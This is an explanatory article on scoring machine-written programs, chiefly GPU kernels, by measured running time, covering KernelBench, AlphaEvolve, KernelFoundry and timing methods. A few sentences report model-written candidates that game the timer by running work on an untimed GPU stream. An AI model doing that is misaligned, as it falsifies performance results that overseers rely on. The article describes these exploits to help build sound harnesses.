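# Measured running time as the fitness score in automated code optimization

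## What it means to score a program by timing it

Automated code optimization uses software to find faster versions of a program. In one established method, a search produces many versions, called candidates, and a program called the harness compiles, tests and times each one on real hardware. The search uses the measured time as each candidate's fitness, the score by which it ranks candidates and keeps the fastest. Engineers have tuned numerical libraries this way since the 1990s. Language models now write many of the candidates, so the search often uses measured time to decide whether to keep code that no person has read.

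### Kernels, compiler passes and schedulers

Much of the recent work concerns GPU kernels, which are functions that run in parallel on many threads of a graphics processor. Stanford's *KernelBench*, a post announcing a public test of machine-written kernels, shows a small one that adds two lists of numbers. Each thread computes its position in the lists, adds the two numbers there and stores the sum. Larger kernels multiply matrices, and they run constantly whenever a company trains or serves an AI model.

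A compiler pass is one step in translating source code to machine code. One pass might delete calculations whose results the program never uses, and another might move a repeated calculation out of a loop. The choice and order of passes affect how fast the finished program runs. A cluster scheduler decides which machine in a data centre runs each job. A bad placement can use up a machine's memory while some of its processors are still free, leaving them idle. The speed of the scheduler's own code matters less than how much of the cluster its placements leave usable.

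One program can run many times faster than another that produces the same output. The Stanford post describes a task that multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. The reference code, written in the machine-learning library PyTorch, builds the full diagonal matrix and then does a general matrix multiplication. Several language models instead wrote a kernel that multiplies each row by the matching diagonal entry, and this ran more than 12 times as fast. On another task, a candidate program ran about three times as fast because it fused four operations into one kernel, so the GPU did not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

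Different versions of a program sometimes do the same arithmetic. In the MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices with three nested loops. The programmer can nest the loops in any of six orders and get the same result.

| Loop order, outer to inner | Running time (seconds) | Simulated cache-miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| i, k, j | 177.68 | 1.0% |
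| k, i, j | 179.21 | 1.0% |
| j, i, k | 1,080.61 | 8.6% |
| i, j, k | 1,155.77 | 7.7% |
| k, j, i | 3,032.82 | 15.4% |
| j, k, i | 3,056.63 | 15.4% |

Every version performs the same 137 billion additions and multiplications, yet the slowest takes 17 times as long as the fastest because it reads memory in a different order. The processor fetches data in blocks of 64 bytes, each holding eight matrix entries, and keeps recent blocks in a small, fast store called a cache. The program stores each matrix row by row. In the fastest version, the innermost loop moves along the rows and uses all eight entries in a block. In the slowest, it moves down the columns, where the next entry is 4,096 places away, so each fetch brings in one entry the loop needs immediately and seven that the cache may discard before the loop returns to them.

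### Evolutionary search

The simplest evolutionary search starts from a working program, makes altered copies, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. A search that keeps only the single best copy can get stuck, because a useful change may depend on an earlier one that brought no gain by itself. Practical systems therefore keep a varied pool of programs, as does *AlphaEvolve*, a Google DeepMind system that several later projects have used. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop in which the system compiles, scores and ranks each new program and returns only the top-ranked correct ones to the pool, balancing speed against diversity in traits such as program length.

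Older searches altered programs at random, by deleting a line, copying one, or swapping two. Most such edits break the program or do nothing. A language model can replace this random step. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, calls the model the generator, the component that introduces variation. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model receives earlier programs with their scores and returns an edit, written as a passage to find and its replacement. Such an edit can draw on techniques from the published literature and change many lines consistently. A separate evaluator, not the model, runs the edited program to rank it, and a plausible idea that scores badly is discarded.

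### Formal and measured fitness

An evaluator can return two kinds of score. A formal score depends only on what the candidate outputs. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a search for the largest graph (a set of points joined by lines) that has some required property. The evaluator runs the candidate, receives a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. Anyone who has the graph can repeat the check on any computer and get the same answer. Anyone can likewise check the arrangement of 593 spheres, all touching a central one in 11 dimensions, that Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced as a new lower bound. If the checking code has a bug, a corrected version can score the saved output again.

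A formal score depends only on the candidate's output *y* and has the form *s = h(y)*. A running time measures a physical event, and its form is closer to *t = T(x, d, m, c, H)*, where *x* is the candidate, *d* the input data, *m* the machine, *c* the machine's condition at that moment (its temperature, clock rate, cache contents and any other programs it is running) and *H* the harness. Two runs of the same candidate will usually give different values of *t*.

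These extra terms are large enough to change which program wins. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, went back to the MIT case study, whose last hand-written version had taken 0.39 seconds against 0.41 for MKL, Intel's professional library. Each of those runs performed the multiplication once. When Schardl repeated the multiplication within a run, the first call was slower than the later ones, and MKL's time fell to about 0.30 seconds while the hand-written version stayed near 0.39. This reversed the order although neither program had changed. On a newer server, an improved hand-written version took 0.052 seconds on 48 cores and MKL took 0.061, but on 24 cores MKL was faster, at 0.082 seconds to 0.092. A search that keeps the fastest candidate would have chosen differently depending on the number of calls per run or the number of cores.

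The candidate program can also affect its own measurement, unlike a graph scored by counting its points. It runs while the clock is running and, in many harnesses, shares memory with the timing code. Like any program, it warms the chip and fills the caches, but it can also change which work is timed. Stanford's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, lists candidates that run their work on one GPU queue while the harness times another, which makes the recorded time too short.

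### Why engineers do not simply calculate the speed

Engineers could avoid these difficulties if they could work out a program's speed from its text. For a long time, they could estimate it well enough by counting operations. *FFTW*, a 1998 paper by Frigo and Johnson on software for the Fourier transform (the calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies), reports that this was no longer true. Their program can assemble one transform from small blocks of code in many ways, and for a transform of 32,768 points they plotted the speed of each assembly against its exact operation count. The counts were within a few percent of one another, but the speeds varied widely, and the fastest assembly did not have the fewest operations. Operation counts still separate a good algorithm from a hopeless one, but they fail to rank close competitors, which a search spends most of its time comparing.

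Caches explain part of this, as the loop orders showed. But even the cache-miss rate does not rank those six versions by speed, because the order j, i, k has a higher miss rate than i, j, k and still finishes sooner.

Parallelism inside the processor can also make a program with fewer instructions run slower. A core contains several units that work simultaneously, and the busiest can hold up the rest. Schardl compared two hand-tuned ways to multiply matrices. One executed slightly fewer instructions (16.4 billion against 16.8 billion) and made less than half as many reads from the nearest cache, but it took 0.063 seconds while the other took 0.052. The slower one relied on instructions that rearrange numbers within a register, and on that chip all of them had to go through a single port that also handled arithmetic. Later Intel chips can send some of these instructions through a second port,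 so the ranking might reverse there.

Many Intel processors lower their clock rate when they execute their widest vector instructions, which process eight numbers at once, and this also slows the other instructions on that core. In Schardl's test, a compiler setting that switched from four-number to eight-number vectors only cut the running time from 0.878 to 0.824 seconds.

Engineers still use formulas where timing would take too long. FFTW's generator of small code blocks chooses among algorithms by minimizing 4*v* + *f*, where *v* is the number of temporary variables and *f* the number of floating-point operations. Frigo and Johnson credit this rule with a typical gain of about 20% over their first generator. Such a substitute for measured time, called a proxy score, is quick to compute and gives the same value every time, but only timing the program can show how well the score predicts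 running time. In their later slides, *The "Fastest Fourier Transform in the West"*, Johnson and Frigo compare the search for the fastest variant with the search for the lowest operation count and label the former "hardware-dependent — unstable answer!"

### From self-tuning libraries to language models

The MIT lecture includes a small example of the alternative. A common way to speed up matrix multiplication is to work through the matrices in square tiles small enough for the cache, and the programmer must choose the tile's width. Leiserson advises choosing it by experiment. Widths of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 took 6.74, 2.76, 2.49, 1.74, 2.33 and 2.13 seconds, so the running time fell up to a width of 32, rose at 64 and fell again at 128.

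ATLAS, a linear-algebra library that Clint Whaley and Jack Dongarra developed at the University of Tennessee in the late 1990s, automated this kind of experiment. On installation it times many versions of its core routines, with different tile sizes and loop structures, and keeps the fastest on that machine. FFTW does something similar for each size of transform. Its planner cannot time every possible plan, so it assumes that the best plan for a small transform is still the best when that transform is part of a larger one. Frigo and Johnson concede that this is false in principle, because the cache will be in a different state, but they found it worked well in practice. The fastest plans differed by machine. For 1,024 points, FFTW chose the factors 8 × 8 × 16 on one processor and 32 × 32 on another.

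The idea spread to compilers in the following decade. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) traces this development from Halide (2013), which separated what a program computes from the schedule for computing it, so that a search could vary the schedule alone. OpenTuner (2014) combined several search strategies in one tool. TVM (2018) and Ansor (2020) added learned cost models, which use earlier measurements to predict which schedules will be fast, so that the system has to time only the promising ones.

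In the early 2010s, William Langdon and Mark Harman at University College London used genetic programming to modify existing human-written kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs. They selected variants by their running time and the accuracy of their output. This field is called genetic improvement. GEVO later applied it to the compiler's internal representation of GPU programs, and DeepMind's AlphaDev used reinforcement learning to search assembly code.

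DeepMind's FunSearch brought language models into this kind of program search in 2023. According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, drew millions of samples from a small model and needed each evaluation to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves hundreds of lines in any language, needs only thousands of samples and can spend hours evaluating candidates on accelerators. Evaluating on accelerators made it possible to optimize kernels for AI chips, and AlphaEvolve sped up such kernels along with other parts of Google's infrastructure. DeepMind's AlphaTensor had earlier searched for matrix-multiplication algorithms with a more specialized method.

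When a language model writes the candidates, the harness also has to guard against code that interferes with the clock. An FFTW plan is a list of factors and code blocks. The planner may pick a slow plan because of a bad measurement, but no plan contains an instruction that interferes with the clock. A language model returns ordinary code, which can contain such an instruction, and the harness has to run that code to score it.

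### KernelBench

Much of the evidence on machine-written kernels comes from one benchmark. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 tasks in three levels: 100 single operations such as a matrix multiplication, 100 short sequences of operations that a good kernel might fuse, and 50 complete neural-network architectures. Each task supplies a reference program in PyTorch and the exact shape of its inputs, and the model must write a faster replacement in any programming language it likes. The harness compares the two outputs on five random inputs and then measures the wall-clock time of both programs over repeated trials. Wall-clock time is the elapsed real time from start to finish, whatever the computer was doing in between. The reference program is the baseline, and its time divided by the candidate's time is the speedup, so 2x means half the time and a value below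 1x means a slower program. To compare models, the benchmark uses a measure called fast_p, the share of tasks with a correct candidate whose speedup exceeds a threshold *p*:

$$\mathrm{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\mathrm{correct}_i \wedge \mathrm{speedup}_i > p)$$

The measure counts all correct programs when *p* = 0, and only those faster than the baseline when *p* = 1.

In the first published results, with one attempt per task on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, the models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. DeepSeek R1 did so on 12%, 36% and 2% of tasks at the three levels, and GPT-4o on 4%, 5% and 0%. Most candidates crashed or returned wrong values, so their speed was irrelevant. When Ouyang and colleagues let a model see compiler errors and timing profiles and revise its code several times, the share on the second level rose from 36% to 72%. These models date from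 early 2025, but *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) still finds that models rarely outperform PyTorch's own compiler on operations limited by arithmetic.

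## The search loop: generate, compile, check, time, select

On KernelBench, a model that revised its code using compiler errors and timing profiles beat PyTorch on twice as many Level 2 tasks as it did with a single attempt. A search system automates this revision and continues it for longer, often generating 40 to 300 candidates per kernel. A new candidate can build on any program in the system's archive, including one from many rounds earlier.

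### One generation

In AlphaEvolve, as Novikov and colleagues describe it, the user supplies a complete starting program, however crude, and marks the blocks of code that the search may change. The user also writes a function named `evaluate`, which runs the program and returns its scores. The search does not rewrite this function, because it lies outside the marked blocks, but the function still calls code that the model has changed.

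Each generation begins with a prompt. In the Intel search system described in *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026), the prompt contains the PyTorch reference code, the fastest kernel so far with its running time, and the last kernel tested with its running time and console output. It also includes the GPU's specification, some optimization advice and a few rules, one of which forbids the model to cache or reuse earlier results. For a kernel that already works, the system can add a report from a profiler, a tool that records how a program used the hardware. The system converts this report into plain text, which might state that the kernel spends its time waiting for memory, reaches 45% of peak bandwidth and might gain from tiling.

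Wiedemann and colleagues describe one generation in which the parent kernel ran in 0.021 milliseconds. The system's record of earlier edits suggested that more elaborate use of memory tended to raise the score, so it added a hint to the prompt that each thread should compute a small block of outputs and hold it in registers, the fastest storage on the chip. The model replaced a flat array with a two-by-two block and rearranged the inner loop to accumulate all four outputs together. The new kernel ran in 0.0195 milliseconds, 7% less than its parent.

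KernelFoundry asks the model for a short analysis followed by the complete new code, while AlphaEvolve usually asks for an edit. Novikov and colleagues also split AlphaEvolve's code writing between two models, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidates quickly and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro to occasionally produce a better one.

KernelFoundry then compiles the code on a machine that needs no GPU. If this succeeds, a second machine runs the kernel on a GPU, compares its output with PyTorch's and times it. A queue gives each GPU only one task at a time, since a second program would disturb the measurement. A candidate that crashes or returns wrong values is still useful, because its error message goes into a later prompt. *Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a system from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the chip maker MetaX, returns the same kinds of information so that the model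 can learn from failures as well as from good programs.

One call to the model can also yield several candidates. KernelFoundry can ask the model to leave values such as the block size open and to list the combinations that would work. The harness times every combination and scores the kernel by the fastest one, so the model doesn't have to guess the best values.

### From a clock reading to a score

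The harness now has a latency (the time the kernel took) and a verdict on correctness, and the search needs one number. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *K-Search*, a system from UC Berkeley, use this formula:

$$J(x) = s \cdot \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{p} \cdot 100$$

Here *s* is 1 if candidate *x* is correct and 0 otherwise, *p* is the candidate's latency, and *p*_ref is the latency of a reference kernel. A score of 100 means the candidate is as fast as the reference. If a kernel must handle several workloads, the search averages *J* over them.

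KernelFoundry's formula gives some credit for partial success. A candidate scores 0 if it does not compile, 0.1 if it compiles but gives wrong results, and between 0.5 and 1 if it is correct. A correct candidate's score is 0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, speedup/target), where the target is 2x by default. The table applies both formulas to three invented candidates, with a reference latency of 40 microseconds.

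| Candidate | Latency (microseconds) | Speedup | K-Search score | KernelFoundry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10 | none, as the output is wrong | 0 | 0.10 |
| Correct but slow | 100 | 0.4x | 40 | 0.60 |
| Correct and fast | 32 | 1.25x | 125 | 0.81 |

The incorrect candidate is the fastest of the three and would win with a score of 400 without the factor *s*. If the correctness test misses the error, the search will select this program as its best and build on it. Timing errors also affect the score directly. Because *p* is in the denominator, a measured time that is 10% too short raises *J* by 11%.

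KernelFoundry caps the speedup score at its 2x target, which limits the effect of an implausibly short reading because a 50x speedup scores no higher than 2x. The cap also prevents the score from ranking kernels with real speedups above 2x. The prompt still shows the kernel with the best running time, and the search found kernels well above 2x.

### Choosing which programs to keep

A search that keeps only the fastest correct program never loses its best result and uses every attempt to improve on it. But it can get stuck when changes speed up the program only in combination. Cao and colleagues give the example of rearranging data in memory so that, after a later edit, one instruction can process several values. Wiedemann and colleagues add that language models tend to propose small variants of whatever succeeded last, so the search settles early on one design.

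Beam search keeps a fixed number of programs, generates new versions of each and retains the best. With a beam of four programs and eight new versions of each, the harness would time 32 candidates per round and keep four. Keeping several programs instead of one protects against a dead end and against one lucky measurement determining the whole search. But the same score selects all four, so they can be near-copies of one program. Hari and colleagues cite Autocomp, which combines beam search with planning to write kernels for accelerators.

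KernelFoundry prevents this with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015. MAP-Elites sorts programs by type and keeps the best of each type. KernelFoundry defines the types by three properties with four levels each, which makes 64 types.

| Level | Memory access | Algorithm | Coordination between threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scattered, or one value at a time | Direct translation of the PyTorch code | None |
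| 1 | Neighbouring values together | Several operations fused | Barriers within a group of threads |
| 2 | Tiles in shared memory | Reformulated calculation | Direct exchange within a subgroup |
| 3 | Several levels of memory, with prefetching | New or asymptotically faster algorithm | Coordination across the whole GPU |

KernelFoundry compares a new candidate only with the program already in its cell. Suppose the slow candidate in the earlier table uses tiles in shared memory and the fast one does not. A search that keeps a single program would discard the slow one. KernelFoundry keeps both, and a later generation may fix whatever made the tiled version slow.

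The system assigns kernels to cells by matching known patterns in the source code, so this step does not depend on measured running time. Pattern matching can detect that a kernel uses shared memory, but not whether it uses it well. A poor kernel may therefore stay in a cell for many rounds if no other kernel is assigned to it.

The search must also choose which stored program to modify next. KernelFoundry can pick a cell at random, favour cells with high scores, or favour cells whose programs have recently led to improvements when edited. It can also run separate populations, called islands, and occasionally move programs between them. AlphaEvolve's archive combines ideas from MAP-Elites and islands. Kernel-Smith builds on OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and sorts its programs by code complexity and overall score.

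In all these archives, a sound idea can fail because its first implementation contains a bug. K-Search addresses this by storing a tree of optimization ideas, each attached to a program that it would modify. A language model gives every untried idea a priority between 0 and 1, and the search picks the idea with the highest priority. It then samples implementations of that idea until seven in a row bring no improvement. After that, the model adds new ideas, revises the priorities of others and deletes those that look hopeless. The search still ranks finished programs by their measured running time.

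Cao and colleagues trace this process for a kernel that computes attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word to earlier ones. The search began with three ideas. The model gave priority to processing several attention heads together, which it predicted would cut memory traffic to a sixteenth. The first good implementation scored 34. At round 42, the model dropped its plan to start from a kernel that splits the sequence among groups of threads, and instead proposed adding that split to the fused kernel. The best version appeared at round 102.

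### Results of KernelFoundry, K-Search and Kernel-Smith

Cao and colleagues compared K-Search with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, a system like OpenEvolve that also rejects candidates too similar to earlier ones. All three used Gemini 3 Pro and had 120 evaluations per kernel, and each search ran three times. The reference kernels came from FlashInfer, a library that experienced engineers have optimized by hand. Three of the four tasks were attention kernels, and the fourth was a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of many small networks.

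| Kernel | K-Search | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention, decoding | 76.0 | 44.2 | 27.7 |
| Latent attention, prefill | 57.4 | 19.5 | 11.3 |
| Latent attention, decoding | 47.1 | 39.9 | 34.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 44.1 | 3.1 | 27.9 |
| Average | 56.1 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

K-Search scored 2.1 times as high as OpenEvolve on average, but its score of 56 means its kernels ran at little more than half the speed of the hand-written ones. Averaging over workloads can also obscure slowdowns. On the first task, K-Search's kernel was slower than its rivals' on some small batches, where splitting the sequence added more coordination time than it saved.

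K-Search did better on a task from GPU MODE, a public kernel competition. After 300 evaluations, it produced a kernel for part of the protein model AlphaFold 3 that ran in 1,030 microseconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 1,074 for the fastest entry in the published ranking. The competition had closed, so Cao and colleagues timed their kernel on their own hardware with the official test program. Because the two times came from separate machines, the 4% difference is weak evidence that the K-Search kernel is faster.

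Wiedemann and colleagues compared KernelFoundry's kernels with those from the AI CUDA Engineer, Sakana AI's evolutionary search system, and timed both sets on the same NVIDIA GPU. On 20 Level 1 KernelBench tasks, the average speedup over PyTorch was 1.24x for KernelFoundry's kernels and 1.01x for Sakana's. On 20 Level 2 tasks, the averages were 2.10x and 1.61x. KernelFoundry used only one of the several language models Sakana used.

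A separate comparison with OpenEvolve is better evidence about the archive, because both systems used the same models. They wrote kernels for Intel GPUs in SYCL, an open programming standard that is less common than CUDA in language models' training data. After 10 rounds on 20 tasks, KernelFoundry averaged a 2.06x speedup and OpenEvolve 1.48x. After 40 rounds the gap was small, at 2.73x to 2.54x, and KernelFoundry had also had an extra stage for tuning block sizes. KernelFoundry's design seems mainly to reduce the number of candidates needed for a given speedup. However, the comparison covers only 20 tasks, and results varied widely between them. KernelFoundry reached 7.96x on one task where OpenEvolve reached 2.02x, while OpenEvolve led by 10.3x to 7.9x on another.

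KernelFoundry's kernels were faster than those in oneDNN, Intel's hand-optimized library, on three of five operations, but its matrix multiplication ran at about a third of the library's speed. On one operation in the language model Llama 3.2, KernelFoundry achieved a 7.9x speedup within ten rounds, which shortened a full pass through the model by 8%.

Kernel-Smith combines a search with a model that Du and colleagues trained for it. They ran 40 rounds of search on each of a set of example programs with Gemini 3.0 Pro and selected the steps that improved the programs most. They then trained the model to make such steps, with the speedup over the parent program as its reward. When they used every step for training, the reward rose but the model learned little, because many prompts already contained better kernels that it could copy. Since the reward depends on measured running times, a systematic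 timing error would also affect the model's weights and carry over into later searches.

Du and colleagues compared models by running each one through the same 40 rounds on KernelBench. Their model had the highest average speedup, at 3.70x, compared with 3.44x for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and 3.33x for Claude Opus 4.6, where any kernel slower than PyTorch counts as zero. Its lead came from the second level. On the third level, which contains complete networks, Claude averaged 2.02x and their model 1.02x. Claude also produced correct kernels more often (99% of tasks against 96%) and beat PyTorch on more of them (77% against 70%).

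The developers of SGLang and LMDeploy, two programs for serving language models, accepted Kernel-Smith's code. In SGLang, a new kernel for one preparatory step ran 4.78 times as fast as the old code, but the time to serve whole requests fell by less than 1% in most of the 24 configurations and rose slightly in one. In LMDeploy, a kernel that ran 1.36 times as fast raised the throughput of the whole system by 1.9% to 3%. In both cases the score is accurate for the kernel, but it does not include the rest of the program, which takes most of the running time.

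### AlphaEvolve's kernels at Google

Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training its Gemini models. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. Engineers had written a heuristic to choose the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one. Changing the tile size changes the order of the arithmetic but not the mathematical result, so this search is less likely to accept a wrong program than one that rewrites a whole kernel.

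The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' version, and Google DeepMind reports that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If nothing else changed, the kernel had taken roughly 5% of training time. Novikov and colleagues chose targets like this because the code runs repeatedly for long periods, so a small speedup can justify a search that uses a lot of computing. Google DeepMind also reports that the search replaced weeks of expert work with days of automated experiments.

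AlphaEvolve also improved an implementation of FlashAttention, which computes attention without storing large intermediate matrices. It edited low-level GPU instructions, which engineers seldom touch and a compiler has usually already optimized. Google DeepMind reports a best-case gain of 32.5%, whereas the 23% gain for matrix multiplication is an average. The company measured both gains itself, on its internal software.

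### The cost of each measurement

Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA timed each part of a search in which a language model made 40 attempts to optimize one kernel. Compiling, running and profiling the candidates took about 79% of the time, and calls to the model took the other 21%. This was a single run, and they note that the split depends on the system, the size of the problem and the speed of the model. If this run is typical, halving the time spent compiling, running and profiling would shorten the search by about 40%, while a model that answered instantly would shorten it by only about a fifth.

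This is why kernel searches test so few programs. FunSearch could sample millions of programs, while K-Search had 120 evaluations per kernel and KernelFoundry had 160 in its comparison with Sakana's system. The model calls for those 160 candidates cost about $5.74 with o3-mini. Incorrect programs use up evaluations too. In ShinkaEvolve's logs for one attention kernel, the vast majority of the 120 evaluations went to candidates that scored zero.

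Repeated measurements compete with new candidates for the same time. If generating, compiling and checking a candidate takes *a* seconds and each timed run takes *b* seconds, a budget of *T* seconds allows

$$n = \frac{T}{a + rb}$$

candidates with *r* runs each. Suppose *a* is 25 seconds and the budget is one hour on one GPU. A kernel that takes 20 microseconds can run 50,000 times in a second, which leaves room for 138 candidates. If the program takes five seconds per run, the hour allows 120 candidates with one run each but only 48 with ten runs. Repeats are therefore cheap for small kernels and expensive for whole applications, where a search may have to save its extra runs for the closest contenders.

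Running work in parallel partly offsets the time that evaluation takes. KernelFoundry can compile on CPUs while its GPUs run tests, and it can spread the timing over several GPUs of the same model. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate if it divides the work among many machines. Novikov and colleagues warn that without this division, slow evaluations delay each new generation and leave less time for improvements to build on one another. AlphaEvolve also tests candidates on small, easy cases first and fully evaluates only those that do well.

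A search can also skip measurements that are unlikely to help. Hari and colleagues had the model describe kernels in a compact language whose compiler rejects invalid designs before the slower steps begin. With the same 40 attempts per problem, GPT-5-mini's speedup over PyTorch rose from 0.40x to 1.27x, and that of the stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 2.04x to 2.85x. They also tested two rules for stopping early. One ends the search when the best kernel beats PyTorch and comes close to the speed-of-light bound, the shortest time that the chip's peak arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth allow. The other ends it after a set number of attempts without progress. In a replay of old logs, stopping early with the best settings for each configuration would have saved 19% to 43% of the model's tokens and kept at least 95% of the speedup.

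Du and colleagues use part of their budget for steadier timing. They warm up the GPU, measure each kernel several times and discard outliers, and they report that this keeps the variation within 1%. They do this because a search repeats its comparisons over many generations. A noisy reading can cause the search to keep a poor kernel or discard a good one, and later candidates inherit the mistake.

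## How a candidate's running time is measured

The 1% variation that Du and colleagues report describes how closely repeated readings agree, but a harness can return nearly the same wrong number every time. This mistake is easy to make on a GPU because the harness runs on the host, the computer's ordinary processor, while the kernel runs on a separate chip with its own queue of work.

### Starting and stopping the clock

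When the harness launches a kernel, the host adds it to a queue called a stream and moves on to its next instruction without waiting for the GPU. A harness that reads the host's clock just before and after the launch therefore times only the queuing. TU Berlin's *Profiling GPU Code* shows this mistake with a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix multiplied by itself, for which the measured time is about 0.0002 seconds. The multiplication takes 250 billion operations, so that time implies 1,250 trillion operations per second, which is more than the peak of about 990 trillion that Stanford gives for an H100 GPU using a less precise number format.

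*GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for software that shares one GPU among several users, launches an empty kernel and deliberately stops the clock without waiting for the kernel to finish. This measures only the time the launch call takes.

To time the kernel itself, the host has to wait for it to finish. NVIDIA's *How to Implement Performance Metrics in CUDA C/C++* places a synchronization call before the second clock reading, which blocks the host until the GPU has finished everything in its queue. MLC's GPU programming guide, *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance*, also synchronizes before the first reading, so that unfinished earlier work is not included in the measured time.

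### Host clock, CUDA events and profiler

The three common instruments for timing a kernel are a synchronized host clock, a pair of CUDA events, and a profiler. CUDA events are markers that the host places in the stream before and after the kernel, and the GPU records a timestamp when it reaches each one. A profiler records when each kernel starts and ends on the GPU.

| Instrument | What the reading includes | What it leaves out |
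|---|---|---|
| Host clock with synchronization | Python code, launch overhead, the kernel, the wait for completion | Nothing that the calling program waits for |
| CUDA events | Kernels, memory copies and idle gaps between the two markers | Host work that does not delay the GPU, and work on streams not tied to the markers |
| Profiler's kernel time | The execution of each kernel | Launch overhead, gaps between kernels, synchronization, Python code |

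In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *cudaLaunchHostFunc + cudaEventElapsedTime?*, a programmer timed the same kernel on a V100 GPU and got 880 microseconds with the host clock and 824 with CUDA events. That difference of 56 microseconds hardly matters for a kernel that runs for 10 milliseconds, but it would be more than ten times the running time of a five-microsecond kernel.

Waiting for the kernel to finish can add even more to the measured time. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), a comparison of three programming languages on a GPU hash table, found that a host that slept while waiting took about 130 microseconds to wake. This delay affected the three programs unequally and made one program's slowest runs look four times as long, although the kernel's own time stayed about the same.

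CUDA events avoid that delay because the GPU records the timestamps itself. Their resolution is about half a microsecond, and NVIDIA warns that measured times for short operations will probably be too long. If an operation uses several streams, the harness must make the end event wait for all of them. Some candidates have exploited harnesses that did not.

MLC used events and two profilers to time an operation on a B200 GPU that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in one kernel and replaces the negative results with zero in another. Events around both kernels gave a median of 105.2 microseconds over 20 runs. Nsight Systems, a profiler that draws a timeline, showed 92.6 microseconds for the first kernel, 10.9 for the second and a gap of 0.2 between them. Proton, the other profiler, gave averages of 87.0 and 11.7 microseconds over 100 calls, or 98.7 in total. Each reading comes from a separate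 run, so the 6% spread reflects both the choice of instrument and changes in the GPU's condition. MLC uses profilers to find the slowest kernel and events to compare implementations.

A profiler can also change the conditions of the run. Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for examining single kernels, may run a kernel several times to collect all its counters, and it can flush the caches and control the clock rate. Some searches, like KernelFoundry, give profiling data to the language model. *CudaForge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limits this data to 24 counters, chosen because they correlate with running time. Adding up a profiler's kernel times is safe only if the kernels run one after another, since the sum for overlapping kernels can exceed the elapsed time.

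Even accurate timestamps give a wrong result if the harness divides by the wrong number of calls. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) describes a simulation in which the summed event times included one more call than the number of timed stages. With ten stages, dividing by ten instead of eleven would overstate the device time by 10%. Comparing a short run with a long run separated the steady time, 188.2 milliseconds per stage, from the extra call. The host clock measured 193.1 milliseconds per stage, so the corrected device time is about 97% of the host time.

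### Launch overhead

Suppose a reference kernel takes 4 microseconds and a candidate takes 2, and each launch adds 10 microseconds. The harness reads 14 and 12, so a true speedup of 2x appears as 1.17x. With true times *t*_ref and *t*_cand and an overhead *o*, the measured speedup is

$$\frac{t_{\mathrm{ref}} + o}{t_{\mathrm{cand}} + o}$$

which approaches 1 as the overhead grows. For kernels of 4 and 2 milliseconds, the same overhead leaves the measured speedup at 1.995x. Dozens of KernelBench's original tasks ran for only microseconds on an H100, which is why Stanford later enlarged them.

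Averaging over many consecutive launches can still hide a speedup. If the host needs 10 microseconds to issue each call and both kernels being compared finish in less time, the GPU sits idle between calls and both kernels measure about 10 microseconds per call. CUDA events do not prevent this, because the idle time falls between the start and end markers. *How to Accurately Time CUDA Kernels in Pytorch* (Atkins and MacLeod, 2023) describes this as the GPU outrunning the CPU and gives two remedies.

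One remedy is to make the GPU wait before the start marker. The code has it sleep for a million clock cycles, about 0.7 milliseconds at the configured clock rate, while the host queues the marker, the kernel and the end marker behind it. The GPU then works through all three without a pause. The other remedy is a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of kernel launches that the host can submit together. If the graph contains 100 calls, the host incurs the submission overhead only once.

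Whether a harness should exclude launch overhead from its timing depends on how the finished kernel will run. Suppose the reference launches four kernels of 1 microsecond each, and a candidate fuses them into one kernel of 4 microseconds. A profiler that times only the kernels shows no speedup. If each launch adds 10 microseconds, a host clock measures 44 microseconds for the reference and 14 for the candidate, a speedup of 3.1x. An application that launches its kernels one at a time may gain that much, but one that already runs them as a graph will gain far less. Hari and colleagues use Nsight Compute's kernel time so that the score reflects only work on the GPU. This suits a search for better kernel code, but it gives a candidate no credit for reducing the number of launches.

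### The state of the machine

The first calls to a new kernel include work that later calls do not repeat. PyTorch may compile code just in time, a library may try several algorithms to find the fastest, the driver loads the kernel onto the GPU, and the memory allocator obtains its first blocks. According to TU Berlin, this one-time work inflates the first measurement by a factor of 10 to 100. Harnesses therefore discard some warm-up runs. A few are enough to complete compilation, but the measured times may take longer to stabilize. When MLC timed a matrix multiplication on a B200, the times were still falling after 50 warm-up calls and had stabilized by 500.

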